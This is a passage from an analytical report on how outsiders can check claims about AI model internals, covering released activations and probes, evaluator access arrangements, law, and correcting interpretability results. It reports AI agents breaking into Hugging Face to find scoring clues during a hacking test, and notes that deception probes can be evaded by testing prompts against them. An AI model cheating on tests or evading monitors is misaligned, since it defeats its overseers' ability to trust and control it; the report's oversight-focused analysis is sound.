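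Releasing only one activation per text would reduce the danger of someone recovering the text. Nikolaou and colleagues needed the activations at every position to do this, and left efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. But a natural language autoencoder can often describe a text's theme from a single activation, so releasing only one doesn't protect a text whose topic is sensitive.

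### Copying a model

Activations could also help a competitor with *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House committees write that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models on a large scale.

An activation contains far more data than an output token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 120,000 takes about 17 bits, while one activation from a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B takes 86,016 bits (5,376 numbers of 16 bits each), or about 5,000 times as many. Much of the data in an activation is redundant, and how much it would help someone copy a frontier model is conjecture.

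The security cost of releasing activations probably depends most on how many are released. A sample of a million, enough to check a claim, is unlikely to help someone copy the model much, because it doesn't let them ask the model anything new, as an account would. The billions of activations that researchers use to train large dictionaries would help more. Even a small release reveals the model's width, which developers of closed models usually keep secret.

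### What dictionaries and probes reveal

A dictionary on its own is nearly useless to attackers and checkers alike. It becomes dangerous only when someone can also change the model's activations, which usually requires the weights. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) notes that researchers have used features to steer several kinds of behaviour, including refusals. Anyone who can weaken a harmful trait this way may also be able to strengthen it.

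Withholding the dictionary for a model whose weights are already public would protect very little. Heidari and colleagues built a direction for evaluation awareness from only 16 pairs of prompts, without a dictionary. Publishing a dictionary saves honest researchers much more work than it saves attackers. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, could use Goodfire's ready-made dictionary and feature labels in AuditBench.

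The example passages printed beside a feature need more care, because the texts that activate it most strongly can be revealing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests whether tools can uncover what Chinese models know about censored topics. Before labelling features using public text, the researchers removed any passage that mentioned those topics so that the examples wouldn't reveal the answers. A developer that took its examples from users' conversations would be publishing private text directly.

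If a developer uses a probe to monitor a deployed model, publishing the probe reveals what the developer is looking for. Someone who also had the weights could privately test prompts until they found ones that no longer triggered it. For a closed model, the risk of such testing is mostly conjectural, because outsiders can't calculate the probe's score for their own prompts.

Secrecy has a drawback too, because outsiders can't discover that a "deception" probe misses politely worded lies if they never see it. A developer could publish a hash of the probe while using it, then release the probe itself after replacing it. Outsiders could then test the probe and confirm that it matches the hash. A developer can't undo a leak, but it can train a new probe, which is much easier than replacing a model.

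### Middle options

A developer that won't publish its newest weights can still give outsiders data to examine. For claims about public benchmarks, it can release the transcripts and a random sample of their activations without exposing private conversations.

A developer can also publish an older model. Once open models have caught up with it in every dangerous area, there is a strong argument that releasing it adds little risk. GLM-5.3 shows that open models can catch up in hacking within months, but the developer would need to check biology and other areas separately. It would also need to consider whether the old weights might help competitors copy its newer models.

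If Anthropic eventually released the weights of Opus 4.6, outsiders could repeat the steering experiment on the model itself. They would be too late to influence its launch, but they could find faults in methods that Anthropic still uses.

| Artifact | Gain for checking | Main risk | Can the developer undo the release? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a frontier model | Very high: outsiders can test new texts and steer | Misuse without filters or monitoring | No | Delay; widen access in stages; give approved inspectors access without copies |
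| Weights of an older model | High for that model; tests methods still in use | Misuse, if open models haven't caught up in every area | No | Worst-case training before release; compare with open models |
| Activations on public text | Moderate: reanalysis, but no steering | Some help with copying; examples for training a translator | No | Release a limited random sample |
| Activations on private text | Moderate, and the only direct evidence about real use | Recovery of users' words | No | Don't publish; use conversations whose authors have consented |
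| Dictionary and labels | High with weights or activations, almost none alone | Steering towards harm, if the weights are public | No, but it adds little to public weights | Take example passages from public text |
| Probes used for monitoring | Moderate: with activations, outsiders can measure errors | Evasion | Partly: the developer can replace the probe | Publish a hash now and the probe after replacing it |

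## Checking closed models through restricted access

A developer that won't publish its model's weights can still offer *restricted access*, which lets approved outsiders study the model's internals without receiving copies of them. The developer can run the outsiders' experiments on its own servers, run the model and the tests inside secure hardware, or let inspectors work in its offices. The value of such a check depends on who chooses the questions, who sees the raw results, what the inspectors may publish, and whether anyone else can repeat the work.

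### The case for deep access

Outside testing began with querying the model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models, in which outside teams apply their own methods. In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and trace a failure to its cause. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code and training data, and pointed out that a developer could allow much of this access without handing over the weights.

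Later results support part of this argument. In AuditBench, tools that read internals added little to good prompting, but in the sandbagging game the auditors restored a model's hidden abilities by training it. So far, deep access seems to help auditors find hidden traits more by letting them change the model and read the company's records than by letting them read activations. Checking a claim about a model's internals, though, requires deep access.

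### Remote experiments and secure enclaves

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service based at Northeastern University, lets outsiders experiment on a model without having a copy of it. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that runs a prompt, subtracts a direction at layer 40 and returns the ten most likely next words. NDIF's software sends the program to a server, which carries out the extra steps while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher requested. This lets researchers study models that are too large for them to run. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needs about 810 gigabytes for its weights alone, at 2 bytes per weight.

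NDIF serves open models, so it has little reason to limit what it returns, but the developer of a closed model would have to. Suppose Anthropic let outsiders repeat the evaluation-awareness experiment on Opus 4.6 by sending pairs of prompts and getting back only the steered model's replies. A thousand replies of 500 tokens would take up about 2 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of a trillion-weight model's weights.

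The outsiders could choose their own prompts and directions, and any other approved user could rerun the experiment as long as Anthropic kept the model available. But Anthropic would see every request and could refuse some. It might also prefer to return only summary scores, which would be a serious loss because raw data can reveal fabrication, as it did with LaCour's survey.

*Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully when the evaluators lack privacy from the developer. A developer that saw the test questions in advance could train its model to pass the test.

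A *secure enclave*, the protected processor area that attested inference relies on, can keep both the developer's weights and the evaluator's tests private. Each side loads its data in encrypted form, and attestation lets both confirm which program is running. Only the outputs they agreed on leave the enclave. This works well for a fixed test, such as measuring a probe's false-alarm rate on texts the developer has never seen, but poorly for exploration, because an evaluator who notices something odd has to negotiate a new program before following it up.

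### Government institutes

Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government institutes access that ordinary customers don't get, including versions of models without their usual safeguards. Government staff can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking that a private evaluator lacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says one benefit of independent evaluation is the freedom to choose which risks to test. But it considers the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. It also says evaluation reports should allow others to replicate the results and analysis. To replicate results on a closed model, a second team needs access to the model as well as a good report.

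### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat broke into Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their findings and the terms they worked under. The three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, one of which the company had added, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, or whether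 OpenAI's safeguards worked.

At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it added 1,196 overlapping transcripts, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board for coordination. To test how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

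This guards well against biased selection, though OpenAI also supplied the list of messages. The investigators had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, but they reported seeing no sign of redaction.

The investigators couldn't question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident. Sol made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they expect that others remain. METR took no payment, but the analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

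OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and paraphrases replaced some of the rest. The investigators say the public version omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where it notes an omission.

They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism even if it takes no money.

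METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Two weeks after the report, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Both reactions are reasonable, since OpenAI gave outsiders unusually rich data but also set the limits of their work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

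Even that investigation didn't examine model internals in the sense used here. It relied mainly on the agents' messages and transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, but that is text the models wrote, and examining their activations might have led to different conclusions.

### The September offers and the evaluators' conditions

In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator.

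*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Amodei also promised evaluators the right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman said he too would welcome evaluators with employee-level access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026).

The evaluators replied within a week. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets five conditions:

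- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
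- The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The exception for intellectual property is the weakest point, because nearly everything an evaluator would want to show about the internals of a company's model could count as a trade secret. A company could therefore meet all five conditions while keeping most of the important evidence private.

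In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) challenges the first condition on different grounds. He points out that people move between the forum's twelve member organisations and AI companies, and that many of the members grew with funding from the effective altruism movement. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to another member, Transluce. If evaluators share funders, board members and assumptions, agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it appears. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, however, and charitable funding is one of the few ways evaluators can avoid taking the companies' money.

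### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

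The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

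Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the violations in detail. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, who rely on staff to explain what the files mean. METR's team, for example, questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put its datasets together. The September letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators.

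### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's terms changed during the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the METR reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact or block their review, but did neither. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know it exists.

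Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This arrangement is convenient, but it gives the evaluators much less privacy than an enclave would.

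The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion that an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably not have published.

However, readers can't judge the disagreement for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But much of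 the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and a second analyst would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

The table compares these arrangements. No one has yet opened the service in the first row to the public for a model like Claude.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who sees raw results | What outsiders may publish | Who can repeat the work |
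|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote experiments on a closed model | Users, within the host's limits | The host; users see what it returns | What the host returns, if its terms allow | Approved users, while the host keeps the model running |
| Secure enclave | The evaluator, within an agreed program | Neither side, beyond the agreed outputs | The agreed outputs | Anyone both sides let run the same program |
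| Government institute | The institute, as far as its access allows | Institute staff | What security and its agreements allow | Another institute with equal access |
| METR at OpenAI | METR and OpenAI together | Three investigators and OpenAI | Everything except OpenAI's redactions | Nobody without OpenAI's help |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the agreed assessment | METR's team and Anthropic | Conclusions, and evidence Anthropic doesn't redact | Another evaluator whom Anthropic admits |

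### What the law requires

So far, the law gives evaluators less than the companies have promised them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The Code leaves open in practice how deep "adequate" access must go, and a developer might think a chat interface is enough where an evaluator would ask for activations. The EU's AI Office is still working on that question, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

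Among US laws, Illinois's SB 315 has the strongest audit requirements. According to MINT Research, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks, but doesn't require developers to give evaluators access.

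A compliance audit may not test a claim about a model's internals. Suppose a company's safety policy says it will search each new model's features for signs of deception. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the search on the right date and filed the results, without checking whether a feature labeled "deception" detects deception.

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to cover embedded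 evaluators. Evaluators would then no longer have to worry that a company might withdraw its invitation, provided the companies didn't also get to choose them.

### Verifying claims or publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote for herself and not for METR, argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather far more evidence, and publish as much of it as they can.

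Cotra calls this *evidence transparency* and expects three benefits. Companies could learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. And other people could assess the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still need to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement.

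She admits that her own team fell short, because its report explained its methods but didn't include the prompts or code. When a language model does most of the reading, a small change to the prompts, such as in how they define "concealment", could change the counts.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report the results publicly. Apollo has since begun a pilot with OpenAI, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

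For claims about model internals, which approach works better depends on how precisely the claim is worded. An inspector could recompute "Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 26 percent of transcripts from this benchmark" in an afternoon. "The model is aware that these actions are transgressive" is too imprecise to check this way, and an inspector who reported it as verified would give it more authority than it deserves. Cotra is right about claims of this second kind. Before anyone can verify this one, someone has to say what observation would show that the model lacked this awareness.

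The strongest objection to Cotra's view is that companies would show evaluators less if they expected everything they showed them to become public. Setting different disclosure rules for different kinds of evidence may solve this. Anthropic may have good reason to hide how it trains its models, but neither security nor competition gives it much reason to hide how often a feature is active on a public benchmark.

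### Restricted access compared with a public archive

Anyone can check a structure in the Protein Data Bank, whereas three people investigated the Hugging Face incident and six work inside Anthropic. A small team, even an excellent one, may lack someone who would recognise a particular mistake.

A public archive also lets people ask questions that nobody planned for. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank to measure how competition affects the quality of research, though biologists built it for a different purpose. The investigators at OpenAI had seven questions. Other outsiders would also like to know how the agents' behaviour arose in training, but they don't have the access they would need to find out.

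Checking an evaluator's conclusions is even harder. When Creswell and colleagues challenged LIGO's first detection, other physicists analysed the same public data and found that the challenge failed. But if someone thinks METR misread the evidence about Anthropic's July models, the best available remedy is for Anthropic to show the same evidence to a second evaluator.

Problems found under restricted access can be fixed surprisingly quickly. OpenAI filled the gaps in METR's data within about three weeks, whereas seven disowned structures kept their normal status in the Protein Data Bank for more than eight years. But outsiders could publish criticism of those structures at any time. Once an inspector's access ends, a mistake missed during the visit may be impossible to find. OpenAI has already switched off the model at the centre of its incident.

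### A few inspectors with the real model

Restricted access has one great advantage, which is that inspectors study the model people use. Suppose an analysis of Claude contains an error. Each of six inspectors has a 20 percent chance of noticing it, and they work independently:

1 − 0.8^6 = 0.74

Suppose instead that thousands of outsiders study an open model, and there is a 50 percent chance that the same error appears in it. No matter how many of them look, their chance of finding the error can't exceed 50 percent, which is lower than the six inspectors' chance.

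The six inspectors' combined chance depends on how independently they work. If they all use the same tools, read the same summaries and share the same assumptions, it could be close to the 20 percent of a single inspector, and the outsiders would have the better chance. This is a good reason to admit several organisations, as the September letter asks, and to choose ones that disagree about method.

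Inspectors can also run experiments designed by outsiders. Researchers could write an experiment, debug it on an open model through a service such as NDIF, and publish the code with a prediction. An inspector inside the company would then run it on the closed model and report the result, whatever it was. The company would have to agree beforehand to let the inspector publish the result, because otherwise readers would hear mostly about the experiments that went well. This approach would suit cheema's question about Mythos 5.2. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, makes the related point in the EconoTimes report that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

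## Recording and correcting errors in interpretability results

Someone who finds an error in a published result still has to reach the people who relied on it. Researchers with open weights and code have revised several well-known findings about model internals, two of them within a year. But readers who go back to the original papers may find no mention of these revisions.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

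In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model chose moves legal on that board.

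They also concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Linear probes, which only multiply and add, were poor at classifying squares as black, white or empty, while probes with an extra layer of calculation did well. This mattered beyond Othello because dictionary learning and steering both assume that models represent concepts as directions.

Li's team had released the weights, data and code, and Neel Nanda used them to look for a simpler explanation. Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the main results took about 20 hours. The clue was a set of neurons that responded to one arrangement of colours on odd-numbered moves and to the reverse arrangement on even-numbered moves. The model predicts moves for both players, so it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

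Suppose one direction has the value +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | +1 | −1 |
| White disc | −1 | +1 |

The value along this direction averages 0 for each colour, so a linear probe for "black" learns nothing from it. To recover the colour, a probe must combine the value with whose turn it is, which the extra layer makes possible.

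The formal paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), appeared in September 2023, eleven months after the original. It reports that linear probes for colour were right at most 75.0 percent of the time and nonlinear ones 98.7 percent, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent. Adding the directions found by these last probes to the activations changed the model's moves about as reliably as the original, more complicated method.

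The model tracks the board, and only the description of how it does so needed correcting. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had at first believed that the representation was nonlinear. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that it would be linear.

Other researchers then extended the work to more models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear representations of the Othello board in smaller models, but a one-layer model didn't use its representation to choose moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board's layout when trained on the game.

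In June 2024 the original paper still described the representation as nonlinear and did not cite the correction. The same was still true of its code page, *Othello World* (likenneth), in March 2026. The page links to a software tool that Nanda released in February 2023, but not to the linear finding.

### Where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model looks up facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, has three steps:

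1. Run the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with some of the original activations restored. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately.

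"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its account of where a model stores facts by changing the weights there with a method called ROME. A small edit to one middle layer could make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, even when the prompt used different words. The paper presented this as support for its account, but it is good evidence only if the same edit fails elsewhere in the model.

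Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating where a model stores a fact usually doesn't show which layer to edit to change it. They tried ROME, a method for editing facts, on 652 facts at nine layers of GPT-J, an open-weight model. On average, the edits achieved more than 96 percent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last.

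They also compared the two methods fact by fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts for which tracing had found a stronger effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

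When nearly every edit works, success varies little, which could hide a real relationship. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed a version of the task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing did predict success there, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

ROME still works, and Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is. Their result undermines the inference that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. That fits part of the result but doesn't explain why edits also work well outside the middle layers.

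This revision also took eleven months. In August 2026, the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* still presented the original account and didn't mention Hase's paper. Its only update notice was about a method for editing thousands of facts at once.

The older account also still appears in newer papers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes ROME as first using causal tracing to identify the parameters responsible for retrieving facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) describes it similarly, but its researchers skipped the tracing and edited their software's default layer. That choice is sensible given Hase's result, but the paper's description of ROME does not explain why.

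### Are single neurons understandable?

Researchers are still arguing about neurons. A *neuron* is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and researchers turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. Anthropic (October 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

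By January 2026, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found that a model's computation could be described as sparsely with neurons as with dictionary features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of *neuron poles* have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

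Cammarata helped create the older view in a 2020 paper with Olah and others, which described a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This circuit became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now calls that interpretation an error because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper Goodfire released on 10 November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison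 passages were random text, which contains few passages that almost fit a neuron's description.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, also defended neurons that month, using a different test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

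One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Unrelated subjects activate this neuron, as Anthropic said in 2023 is true of many neurons, but what it adds to the model's computation has a single function. Both findings can be true, and the 1 percent figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, because the two measure different things.

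Neurons have had mixed success in safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An outside check of Goodfire's paper took 18 days. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a version of the switching-off test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Larger ordinary models needed more neurons per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, but those neurons were a smaller share of the model's total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

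Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent is the share of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept in the chosen blocks. They left untouched another block that is active on every token, and the check also showed that, counting that block, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. This usefully corrects how sparse the model looks, but it doesn't show that the neurons are hard to understand. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent claim next.

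All the language models these groups named are open. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques work on closed models, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

| Original claim | What made the check possible | Time to revision | Does the original point to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
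| Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly | Its weights, data and code | 11 months | Not in the paper in June 2024, nor on the code page in March 2026 |
| Causal tracing and successful edits show where facts are stored | Open weights, the editing method and a public set of facts | 11 months | Not on the project page in August 2026 |
| Neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network | Open weights of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and other models | 3 years, and still disputed | There is no settled correction yet |

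More revisions to interpretability results are likely. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that probes, dictionaries and even causal methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

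### What existing records leave out

Anthropic's changelog for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card records corrections such as the revised web-search score, which is more than many research papers do. But the changelog is part of the system card, and people often quote claims without it. If Anthropic withdrew a sentence about what a model is "aware" of, people who had quoted it elsewhere would have no reason to check the changelog.

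Feature labels can change after someone cites them. Neuronpedia's page for one Llama 3 feature labels it "first-person plural pronouns and their surrounding context". According to the page, GPT-4o mini wrote the label and nobody has scored it. The page also has a button for generating a new label with a newer model. Anyone who cites a label should therefore copy its exact wording and record the date and the model that wrote it.

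Flaws in a dictionary are harder to deal with because other research depends on it. When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it said a new training technique had fixed certain flaws in the original. The fix helps people starting new projects, but it doesn't identify which earlier results the flaws affected. The Sloan survey's astronomers handled a similar problem better by reissuing the affected data.

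Errors of this kind can also reach governments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in a policy submission that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The problem was unsolved then and still is. Some critics partly blamed Anthropic's enthusiastic promotion of its research. Defenders replied that its researchers had been clear about how much work remained, and in May 2024 Olah told *The New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead. The firm deserves most of the blame, but an official who doubted the claim had no obvious place to look up which interpretability claims had survived testing.

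### What a correction record would need

A useful record would give each claim a permanent identifier, because papers and system cards often contain some claims that hold up and others that don't. Each entry would quote the claim exactly, name the model version, and link to the supporting weights, data and code, or state that they are private. It would also show whether the claim is standing, disputed or withdrawn.

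These three statuses aren't quite enough. If nobody outside a company can test a claim, calling it "standing" makes it look as though it has survived a challenge. A fourth status, "untested", would prevent this. Some entries might look like this:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board | Standing | Two teams changed the board in its activations, and its moves changed to match |
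| Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly | Disputed, or withdrawn if the original team agrees | Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reach 99.6 percent |
| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | Disputed | Tracing barely predicts where edits work |
| About 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Untested | Outsiders have the weights, but the labelling test is still to come |
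| Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 26 percent of transcripts from one benchmark | Untested | Anthropic keeps the necessary tools private |

Outsiders should be able to dispute a claim without the original team's permission. To discourage frivolous complaints, the record's editors could require each complaint to identify a specific error and include the code or data that demonstrates it, then give the original team a month to reply. If the complaint meets that standard, the editors should mark the claim "disputed" whether or not the team has replied. Marking it "withdrawn" would require the team's agreement or a decision by an independent panel. The Protein Data Bank had no such intermediate status for the structures it held when their author's university disowned them.

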